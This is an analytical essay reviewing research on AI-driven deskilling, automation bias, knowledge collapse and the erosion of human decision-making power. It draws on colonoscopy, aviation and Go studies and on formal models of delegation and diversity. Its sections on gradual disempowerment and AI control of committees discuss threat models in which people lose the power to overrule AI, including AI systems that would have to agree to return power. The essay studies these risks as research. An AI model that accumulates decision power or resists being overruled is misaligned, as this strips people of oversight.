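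*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations, respectively. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed than at the start.

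Both results can be true, and Pedersen and colleagues point to the timing. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others in the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear might last while doctors still use the AI for some patients and fade after they stop. The average examination in the Norwegian third phase took place at least four months after the average one in the second, so a dip in the first few weeks would hardly show in the results.

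The studies also measured different things. AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas, and a doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm growths would do worse on the Polish measure but no differently on the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from using the AI. Perhaps they never relied on it, in which case removing it would not have made them worse.

The two results are largely compatible. In the Polish study, the odds ratio was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), meaning the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For the experienced Norwegians, it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). If the two measures are roughly comparable, a modest loss, with an odds ratio around 0.8, would fit both studies.

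The Polish situation is more relevant to a crisis, because doctors at a hospital that loses its AI in a cyberattack would have been using it until the attack rather than having stopped months earlier. If the loss of skill is real but fades within weeks, it would matter in a sudden outage but much less in a long one.

In the test from the first section, these figures make U 28.4 and H 22.4. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which AI raised detection by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI did the same for the Polish doctors, A would be 37.4 or 42.4, and using it would raise overall detection as long as it worked more than 40% or 30% of the time, respectively. But studies of everyday practice, including the Norwegian one, have often found little or no gain for experienced doctors. If the gain were only 2 points, the AI would have to work more than 75% of the time. With no gain,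 any loss of skill would make using AI worse overall than not using it. So whether the Polish drop matters depends at least as much on how useful the AI is as on how much skill the doctors lost.

Some evidence even suggests that AI can build the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared young doctors in their first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer on the inspection, and the researchers suspect that frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. However, each group had only three doctors, so the difference in detection could easily have other causes.

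### Following a machine that is wrong

The evidence that people over-trust AI is more dramatic, even though their skills were intact. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct at first, to build confidence, and then wrong in 12 of the next 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in only 19.8% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

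A second experiment in the same review tested what happens when the AI misses something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The missing prompts made the readers less likely to find these cancers, so the response with a faulty AI fell well below H in the first section's formula.

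Both experiments included far more AI errors than a working system would make, so they do not show how often this happens in clinics. In ordinary use, AI often helps. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. But a crisis may well raise the AI's error rate, and knowing about the problem may not protect people enough. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty advice still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice.

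### Pilots and accountants

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, or recognising instrument failures.

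Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. As with the students and programmers, which skills people kept seems to have depended on whether they went on thinking while the machine worked. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost.

If the pattern is general, it is bad for crisis response, because drilled physical skills held up while the skills a person needs to understand an unfamiliar situation suffered. A simple test of manual skill could also be falsely reassuring, since an airline that checked only whether its pilots could land by hand would have found little wrong with them.

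*The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the few cases in which a whole organisation went back to working without its software. An accounting firm had used a program to manage fixed assets, which are long-lived possessions such as machinery whose value accountants write down year by year. When the firm stopped using the program, the staff found that they no longer knew how to do this work themselves. The loss had gone largely unnoticed while the program ran, and the firm had to find ways to recover the knowledge.

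*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites this study to argue that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself once they withdraw a system. One firm cannot show how common that is. But the case shows, as the experiments cannot, that staff who had known the work lost the ability as a group after years of not doing it, leaving no colleague who had kept it up. The firm did recover, but it had calm conditions and time to relearn, which a crisis might not allow.

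### The objection from earlier tools

The worry that tools weaken skills is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make learners forgetful because they will rely on it instead of their memories. The king may have been right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain that ability. One view is that handing over a task frees people for better ones, so the skills they lose should be weighed against what they gain.

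Calculators are a closer comparison because researchers have tested their effects, and the alarm about them was mostly wrong. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade (roughly age nine or ten), when children were still learning the arithmetic that calculators did for them. Sustained use in that grade seemed to hold average pupils back in basic skills.

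The best evidence against the view that using AI erodes human skill comes from professional Go players. Since the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players have trained with AI that is far stronger than any human. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They found that after AlphaGo, the quality of human play rose markedly and players tried more new moves.

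But Go players do not delegate their decisions to AI. They study with it and then compete without it. They earn their living by their unaided skill, and every tournament tests it. In most jobs the employer pays for the output, however it was produced, so nobody would notice if the worker's own ability declined. The Go case supports the view that AI can teach, but it is little evidence that people keep their skills when they let AI decide for them.

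Liu and colleagues respond to the calculator comparison by arguing that some skills are steps towards others. A pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions. Fan adds that earlier tools took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that machines could not do. In records of more than 570,000 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant, students most often handed over the harder work of creating and analysing, so it is less obvious what schools should teach next. Fan cautions that this does not prove any loss of learning, since we cannot tell from the records what the students could do alone.

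This objection has a gap when applied to crises, which its supporters seldom address. The freed time may well go to better things and make a society richer and cleverer, but that helps in an emergency only if those things are useful there or the tool still works. Older tools such as writing and calculators tend to remain available, because a written page needs no electricity and a broken calculator is easy to replace. An accountant who has learned to advise clients because software freed her time has gained a valuable skill, but it does not help her if the software stops working when the accounts are due.

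### What nobody has tested

This evidence is thin on long-term effects, which matter most to the claim about society. The assistant trials lasted minutes and the Polish comparison covered six months. The Norwegian study ran for more than three years, but each doctor used the AI for only part of that time. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall. However, doctors would normally improve with three years of experience, which could hide a loss of skill. Claims about what happens after a decade rely on models that extrapolate from much shorter periods.

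Hardly any of these studies involved an emergency. Casner's simulator study came closest because it included some non-routine flights, but the pilots were working in their own field and nobody was in danger. Stress could make rusty skills worse, but it could also make people concentrate harder than paid volunteers with an AI assistant in a sidebar. Apart from the one at the accounting firm, the studies tested people individually.

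According to Fan, the studies that can identify an effect on unaided skill are small, and most datasets large enough to describe a population do not record unaided skill. One exception is a dataset of 3.2 million interactions that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed from a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones. We would expect this pattern if better AI-assisted work were hiding a loss of skill, although other things also changed for students in those years.

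The argument depends on comparing people who delegate with people who never have, and that comparison is also getting harder to make. In two of their early pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin told the control group not to use AI. About a third of the group used it anyway in the first study, and about a quarter did in the second, after a stricter warning.

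## When lost capacity becomes hard to recover

The accounting firm that gave up its software had time to relearn the work, and could presumably find people elsewhere who still knew how to do it. If a whole profession lost a skill, there might be nobody left to teach it. If a port automated its ships and stopped taking on apprentice harbour pilots, for years it would hardly notice, because the existing pilots could still step in. Once they had retired, the port would need at least 14 years to train a replacement, if it could find a teacher.

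Training can stop before AI is able to do the job, because firms and students who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to spend money or years on learning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Training can also stop by accident. Beginners in many trades learn by doing the simple jobs, and *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) cites work by Ide on how automating those jobs can weaken the transfer of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from experienced colleagues but seldom write down.

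Institutions also reorganise around AI. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might hire fewer radiologists, book more patients per day and sign contracts that assume the faster pace. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out that removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complex, even if people wanted to.

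A loss of capacity can be severe without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how little influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they never regain it, and does not count temporary delegation as permanent loss. This distinction matters mostly for later crises. A skill that takes five years to rebuild is no use in a five-week flood, but a society that can relearn it may be ready for the next crisis.

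### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer the most explicit argument that such a loss could be sudden and nearly permanent. Their model follows two quantities. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Skill changes over time like this:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

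The part before the minus sign is learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill to build on (H + ε). The small number ε is what someone with no skill can still pick up from schools or books. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, at rate β, and it grows with delegation.

Suppose people have half their full skill (H = 0.5) and ε = 0.01. If they delegate a share D of their tasks, they gain skill at α × 0.51 × 0.5 × (1 − D) and lose it at β × 0.5 × D, where α is the learning rate and β is the forgetting rate. When they delegate half their tasks, their skill grows only if α is more than about twice β. When they delegate 90%, α must be more than about 17.6 times β. With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), people at this level start to lose skill once they delegate more than about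 46% of their tasks.

Delegation has its own equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ, and when others delegate, at a speed set by δ. D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population. The two equations form a feedback loop in which delegation lowers skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegation.

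Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, 50 times over for each of 50 values of K. Average skill at the end fell steeply within a narrow range:

| AI capability (K) | Human skill at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They put the threshold near K = 0.85. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations. They also tested the view that people who hand over one skill will put the freed time into another. In a version with two skills, moving the freed time helped only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other.

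### How much the threshold shows

Lost skill is nearly impossible to recover in the model largely because of how Park and colleagues wrote the learning term. It makes learning depend on existing skill, so people with none can hardly start, and if ε is zero, they never do. The paper justifies this partly by comparison with bacteria that live inside insects and have permanently lost genes, but societies, unlike these bacteria, have manuals, recordings and foreign experts to learn from.

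Even so, the equation doesn't support the paper's strongest claim, that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. With no delegation and the baseline rates, the equation gives about 92 time units for people to go from no skill to half skill. The paper's supplement gives roughly 2,000, apparently because it treats the slow initial rate of learning as constant, although learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8, which is correct for people who start with 1% of full skill. Under full delegation, skill takes about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so in this model people regain skill about as fast as they lose it.

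People in the model become trapped because of its delegation equation. Social pressure can only increase delegation, and people with no skill will delegate to any AI, however poor. They have no way to decide together to stop. If the AI were banned or destroyed in a war, delegation would fall to zero and skill would begin to return, but too slowly to help in the crisis itself.

The figure of 0.85 also depends on how the simulation is set up. Without random variation, a fully skilled society that delegates nothing is stable at any K below 1. When the researchers started the equations at 95% skill and 2% delegation, skill stayed near its maximum until K reached 1. The simulations behind the 0.85 figure add random variation and start at 80% skill and 10% delegation. A society that started with more skill might keep it even with more capable AI.

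Park and colleagues estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores by expert scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. One disputed bar exam result is enough to lower GPT-4's K from 0.86 to 0.83, just below the threshold. Exam scores are also a poor guide to how much of a doctor's or lawyer's job AI can do, and people's willingness to delegate also depends on price, law and trust.

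The forgetting rates have weak support too. Park and colleagues estimated each one from a single result, and a rate can be chosen to fit any single result. For doctors, they used the Polish colonoscopy study and got a loss of 2% a week. The later Norwegian study found no such drop. At 2% a week, doctors would lose about 96% of their skill in three years, but Okumura's three-year study found no fall in doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI.

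Park and colleagues' main statistical test uses school mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, and treats internet use as a proxy for delegation. Their skill equation, which has three parameters, closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries (R² = 0.946). But countries changed in many other ways as they went online. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and then to 472 in 2022, so more than half of the decline came in the four years that included the pandemic. The test also leaves out the delegation equation, which the threshold depends on. They call the threshold a hypothesis and acknowledge that current evidence bears on their decay rates but not on whether a threshold exists.

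AI now matches or exceeds experts on many tasks, which puts K at 1 or above for them. In the model, full dependency is then inevitable wherever a society starts. Taken literally, this means it is too late to stay below the threshold, and people will lose those skills unless something outside the model makes them practise. The loss could still be slow for some skills. At the paper's forgetting rates, airline pilots' skill would take about 29 years to halve, while colonoscopy skill would take about 35 weeks.

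Professional Go players improved after AI overtook them, contrary to the model's prediction that they would forget how to play. Park and colleagues could reply that Go is a narrow skill, the same reason they give for calculators doing little harm. But the model also leaves out rewards for unaided skill, such as those tournaments give, so its prediction is more plausible for jobs without such rewards.

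### A rival assumption about learning

The model in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes instead that learning requires practice but no existing skill, so beginners improve fastest. This one difference leads to a very different result. A worker who uses AI half the time ends up at half their potential, but regains skill after they stop using it. With the paper's main learning rate, someone who had lost all their skill would be halfway to full skill in about 2.3 years, or about 7 years in an occupation where expertise takes roughly a decade to build.

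Permanent loss is still possible in this model, but it comes from choices about using AI. It occurs when AI helps the least skilled workers so much that full delegation is worthwhile for them, but adds little for the most skilled. In one example, workers whose skill starts below a third of their potential delegate more and more until they have no skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

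The person who makes that choice may not bear the loss. In another example, a manager who expects to stay three years has a worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The manager's choice leaves the worker's skill about 14% lower in the long run. A firm's managers may likewise have left before a crisis reveals what its staff can no longer do.

### How shared knowledge could drain away

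A society also depends on knowledge that no one person holds. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how accurate AI could reduce this knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People usually learn both through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and may also publish an explanation that helps thousands of others. But when she decides how hard to try, she mainly considers her own system.

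In their model, AI supplies the knowledge of the particular case. Each person decides better with it and sensibly puts in less effort, but this also reduces what everyone adds to general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λE))

E is everyone's total learning effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. Suppose that Σ² is 0.1 and effort adds 5 units of general knowledge each period. General knowledge, X, then stays at 5. If effort halved and stayed at that level, X would settle at about 3.9. But effort would fall further, because people have less reason to learn about a particular case when they have less general knowledge.

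Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. Their elasticity is the percentage by which effort changes when the reward changes by 1%. When little general knowledge (X) is left, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people choose to make shrinks in proportion to X raised to half their elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than needed effort, and there is a tipping point below which general knowledge disappears completely. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting level.

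An elasticity of 4 is very high and means that people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the reward for learning halved. Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis is purely theoretical and does not estimate the real figure. Below 4, better AI still erodes general knowledge, but that knowledge recovers if the AI becomes less accurate or people stop using it. A summary by the MIT Stone Center gives professions with mandatory training as an example of fields where learning is "sticky" and AI would erode knowledge without eliminating it. Many of the people a society needs in a crisis, such as doctors and pilots, work in these professions.

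AI might also affect the incentive to learn in different ways. Fudenberg and Levine model a researcher who is tempted by quick results. Having AI available can lead the researcher to drop a long project for a short one, even if they don't use the AI, because the long project now takes more self-control. But in some cases AI leads the researcher to acquire skills they would otherwise have neglected.

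The collapse to zero requires another strong assumption, that AI creates no general knowledge. AI already creates some in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-created knowledge to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. If people can reach or understand the new knowledge only through AI, it improves crisis response while the AI works but adds little to people's ability to respond when the AI fails.

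Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can best replace. Fewer questions may not mean less knowledge, since many of the missing ones may have been repeats. Losing unusual questions would matter more, because their answers might help in an unfamiliar emergency.

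### Who can still decide

People might keep their skills and knowledge but lose the power to use them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if it needs every member to do so. Their model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

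Consider a city's emergency committee with five members who decide by majority. Any three can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over seats one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

| Members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

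In a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, human control falls faster than the number of human members. Replacing one person with an AI reduces the number of human members by a fifth but eliminates six of the ten three-person groups that could pass a decision on their own. With three AI members, people can no longer pass anything without an AI's vote.

Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose control in three ways, one of which is giving AI systems votes. Another is removing people without replacing them. If automation cuts the five-member committee to three people, any two can decide, and if only one is left, that person decides alone. The third is agenda control, where AI shapes the options that people see. If an AI has reduced twenty evacuation plans to three, the committee cannot choose a plan the AI left out. Counting members and votes would not reveal this loss of control,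 because all five members could still be human.

This process ends in what Moon and Boudreaux call a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The committee would effectively reach it if its three AI members ran on the same system and always voted alike. But a committee of five people that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five. Whether a terminal state means humans have lost control therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition.

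The claim that people could not return from this state relies on arguments beyond the mathematics of coalitions. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says that the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, and that people might no longer have the expertise to use it. These concerns are reasonable, but some AI members of a committee may be easy to remove if a mayor or a court outside it still has the authority to remove them.

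The model covers who makes decisions but not how good those decisions are. A committee run by AI might evacuate a city faster than any human committee. The loss of control would matter most when the AI was wrong, because people would then need both the skill to notice the error and the votes to overrule it.

### Competition and gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give a broader reason why people might be unable to reverse course. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. People influence these institutions openly, by voting or boycotting, but also because the institutions depend on their work. If AI can do that work, people lose the second kind of influence.

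Competition then pushes people out of decision-making even if nobody wants this. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. Keeping staff trained to take over from an AI also costs money every year and earns it back only in a crisis, so a firm that does this could lose its customers to cheaper rivals long before a crisis comes.

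Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics, which makes it harder for voters to protect jobs. In the most extreme case, the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. Society would then be less resilient even if the AI systems kept running well.

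The obvious objection is that people would notice the loss of capacity and stop it. Governments tightened airport security quickly after the attacks of September 2001, and San Francisco's officials held a hearing after the robotaxi stoppages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the change until people had too little influence to reverse it. Their argument is more convincing for a slow loss of economic power than for a loss of crisis capacity, because crises interrupt prosperity. A series of moderate failures could warn a society in time, though a single very large one might not.

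Governments can also limit the effects of competition. Banks must hold reserves and airliners must carry two pilots, and because these rules apply to every competitor, no firm loses business by complying. Competition removes human backup mainly where nobody requires it. The argument that competition removes human backup is stronger for countries, since no government can impose its rules on its rivals, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

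Kulveit and colleagues assume that present institutions serve people fairly well, which some critics doubt. If the wealthy already decide most policy, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the argument supposes. But the argument is not much less worrying in that case, because people with little influence are also badly placed to resist losing the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that already exist, but they don't estimate how strong these are or how long the process would take. Their argument that the losses would be irreversible depends on several of them happening together. A society that kept human control of one major institution, such as the courts, might use it to recover the others.

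### Telling a threshold from a gradual decline

If human capacity declines gradually, a society can wait for clear evidence of harm and then reverse the decline. If there is a threshold, waiting could be a serious mistake. Park and colleagues propose two tests for a threshold. If one exists, skill should fall abruptly as AI improves past some level, and it should not return when the AI is taken away.

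To test for an abrupt fall, researchers would have to measure unaided skill repeatedly in many workplaces that use AI of different quality. An average for a whole profession could hide abrupt falls, because if each hospital crossed its own threshold in a different year, the national average would decline smoothly.

Recovery may be easier to study, because the models make different predictions about how its speed changes. In the equation by Park and colleagues, people who have fallen to 5% of full skill recover slowly at first and then faster. With no delegation, getting from 25% to 45% takes them about half as long as getting from 5% to 25%. In the model by Caosun and Aral, the second step takes about 30% longer than the first. A study would have to find people who had lost most of a skill and test them several times as they relearned it.

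Another way to test for a threshold is to compare similar hospitals that use the same AI but began with differently trained staff. If there is a threshold, the hospitals could end up far apart, whereas in a gradual decline they should end up at about the same level. Planned outages could also give early warning. Park and colleagues note that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so a control room could track whether its staff are taking longer to get back to normal after each short outage.

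No experiment so far can settle the matter. Park and colleagues see early support in the Turkish school trial, where students whose AI tutor gave only hints did about as well in the exam as those without AI. But that trial compared groups of students and did not follow anyone through a loss and a recovery. The Norwegian doctors did go back to working without AI, but they had lost too little skill for their results to show a threshold.

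## How differences between people help a society cope

Premise 2 of the argument is that variety, as well as practice and effort, maintains a society's capacity to respond to crises. A society can lose variety even if nobody in it loses a skill. If every hospital trained its doctors the same way, or every farmer grew the same wheat, each might do better in ordinary years, but all might fail in the same emergency.

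Diversity can mean several things. A society has diverse skills if its members can do different things, such as set a bone or restart a pump. It has diverse ways of thinking if people with the same skill approach a problem differently. Its values and ways of life are diverse if people want different things and live differently. Its institutions are diverse if separate bodies, such as independent hospitals, charities and levels of government, make decisions under their own rules. A group can have one kind of diversity without another. An army, for example, has very diverse skills but a single chain of command. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, which classifies diversity differently, warns that conflating such concepts can lead to unjustified inferences, because the reasons for valuing one kind may not apply to another.

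### Insurance against bad years

A hypothetical society can live by fishing or herding, and it puts each year's output into the next year's work. Wet and dry years are equally likely. In a wet year, fishing multiplies output by 2.0 and herding by 0.3. In a dry year, the figures are reversed.

If everyone fishes, a wet year and a dry year together multiply output by 2.0 × 0.3, or 0.6. This is equivalent to about 0.77 a year, so output shrinks in the long run. If half the people fish and half herd, and they pool their output and divide it equally, the multiplier is (2.0 + 0.3) / 2, or 1.15, every year. After ten wet and ten dry years, the fishing society would have 0.6% of its original output, while the mixed society would have more than 16 times its original output.

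The fishing society's expected multiplier in any single year is also 1.15, so a planner who looked only one year ahead would see no reason to prefer the mix. The difference comes from compounding, because a society that has lost 70% of its output must more than triple what remains to recover.

The mix of fishers and herders protects people only if the two groups share. Suppose each group starts with 50 units. After a wet year the fishers have 100 and the herders 15, so the fishers must give the herders 42.5 units to leave each group with 57.5. If each group kept what it made, both would shrink in the long run, just as the uniform society does.

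The two ways of living also have to fail at different times. If one year in ten were bad for both, cutting each to 0.3, the mixed society would grow by only about 0.5% a year. So it would matter if AI made people's decisions more alike, even if it made each decision slightly better.

Variety also stops helping if one kind of year is common enough. With the same multipliers, a society of fishers outgrows the even mix once more than about 71% of years are wet. Above about 87%, keeping any herders lowers long-run growth. But a society has to estimate how often wet years occur from its own past, and after a century of wet years it might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need herders.

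The ecologists Yachi and Loreau proposed a similar idea, the insurance hypothesis, in 1999. They argued that having more species makes an ecosystem steadier, because some do well when others do badly, and may also raise its average output. Grassland experiments have found the steadying effect, but at least one large set of experiments found no sign that well-suited species raised average output by becoming dominant. The society of fishers and herders gains only from the steadying effect, which is enough to turn decline into growth.

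### Control needs enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), gave a more general reason for variety. His law concerns any regulator, such as a thermostat or a government, that tries to keep something steady while disturbances push it around. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Variety here means the logarithm of the number of possibilities. V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses the regulator can make, and V(E) the variety left in the outcome. K is the variety that passive buffers, such as a sea wall or a grain store, absorb before anyone has to act.

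Suppose a city faces 16 kinds of emergency and has four possible responses. In base-2 logarithms, V(D) is 4 and V(R) is 2. Without buffers, V(E) is at least 2, so there are at least four different outcomes, but the city wants only one, in which everyone is safe. If a sea wall cut the kinds of emergency from 16 to eight, K would be 1 and the city would need at least eight responses to guarantee that outcome.

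The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. In practice, one response often works for many problems. An evacuation can save people from a flood, a fire or a chemical leak. *The Law of Requisite Variety* mentions a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment.

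Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee control. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a regulator must be able to select a suitable response, which becomes harder as the number of options grows. Ashby's law therefore supports having a wide range of skills and tools, and people who know when to use them. The law applies regardless of who has the skills. One well-trained crew with good equipment could have more responses available than a hundred people with very different views.

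### Whether diverse teams solve problems better

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for diverse ways of thinking in their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They compared a randomly chosen team with a team of the best individual problem solvers, and found that the random team can do better because the best solvers tend to think alike. In *Making the Difference*, Page distinguishes this benefit from insurance, where one member's good luck makes up for another's bad luck. A diverse team gains because its members' tools work better in combination.

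For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Each solver starts from one of them and either finds a better one or gets stuck.

| Starting solution | Ann reaches | Bob reaches | Carol reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Ann and Bob are the two best solvers, but both get stuck at 3, so as a team they do no better than Ann alone. Carol is the weakest, but she and Ann always reach the best solution if they take turns, because Carol can carry on from 3, the only place where Ann gets stuck.

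The theorem in the 2004 paper needs these conditions:

- There is a finite number of solutions, and no two are equally good.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver who is stuck gains nothing by trying again.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
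- Team members work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped.

Solvers are then drawn at random from this pool, and the same one can be drawn more than once. With probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the N₁ individually best of N drawn at random.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), pointed out that the original theorem was false because it lacked the condition about ties, and argued that the corrected one is trivial. Suppose we choose among six solvers by throwing a die. A random group chosen with 50 throws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best solver at least 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of that one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group does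 better because it includes every solver. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, where Page had recommended applying it.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends this criticism by proving simpler versions of the theorem that need neither copies nor random selection. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and argues that they overlook how social scientists use mathematics. A theorem can be easy to prove and still worth knowing. It is easy to check that Bob adds nothing to Ann, but a manager who ranked the three by their scores would have hired him. Thompson is right, though, that a proof about copies doesn't show how often such hiring mistakes happen.

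The 2004 paper also included a computer simulation, which did not use copies. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 12. It looked ahead by each number in turn and moved whenever the solution there was better. This gave 1,320 possible solvers. Across 1,000 such problems, teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82 and teams of the nine best averaged 92.53. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers for a given problem tended to share the same few numbers, so they looked in the same places.

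Variety seems to explain the result of Hong and Page's simulation, although Thompson, who also ran it, thought it showed the value of randomness. Teams chosen to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than typical random teams. But that measure treats the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though they use the same numbers. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different numbers as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones.

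Grim and colleagues objected instead that, because the values were random, the "best" solvers on one problem were merely lucky and did no better than others on the next. When the researchers made neighbouring solutions more alike, skill began to carry over between problems, as we would expect of real experts. Teams of the best solvers then did slightly better than random teams, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 in one example (on a different scale). Random teams did better again when the solvers had a much wider range of numbers to draw on.

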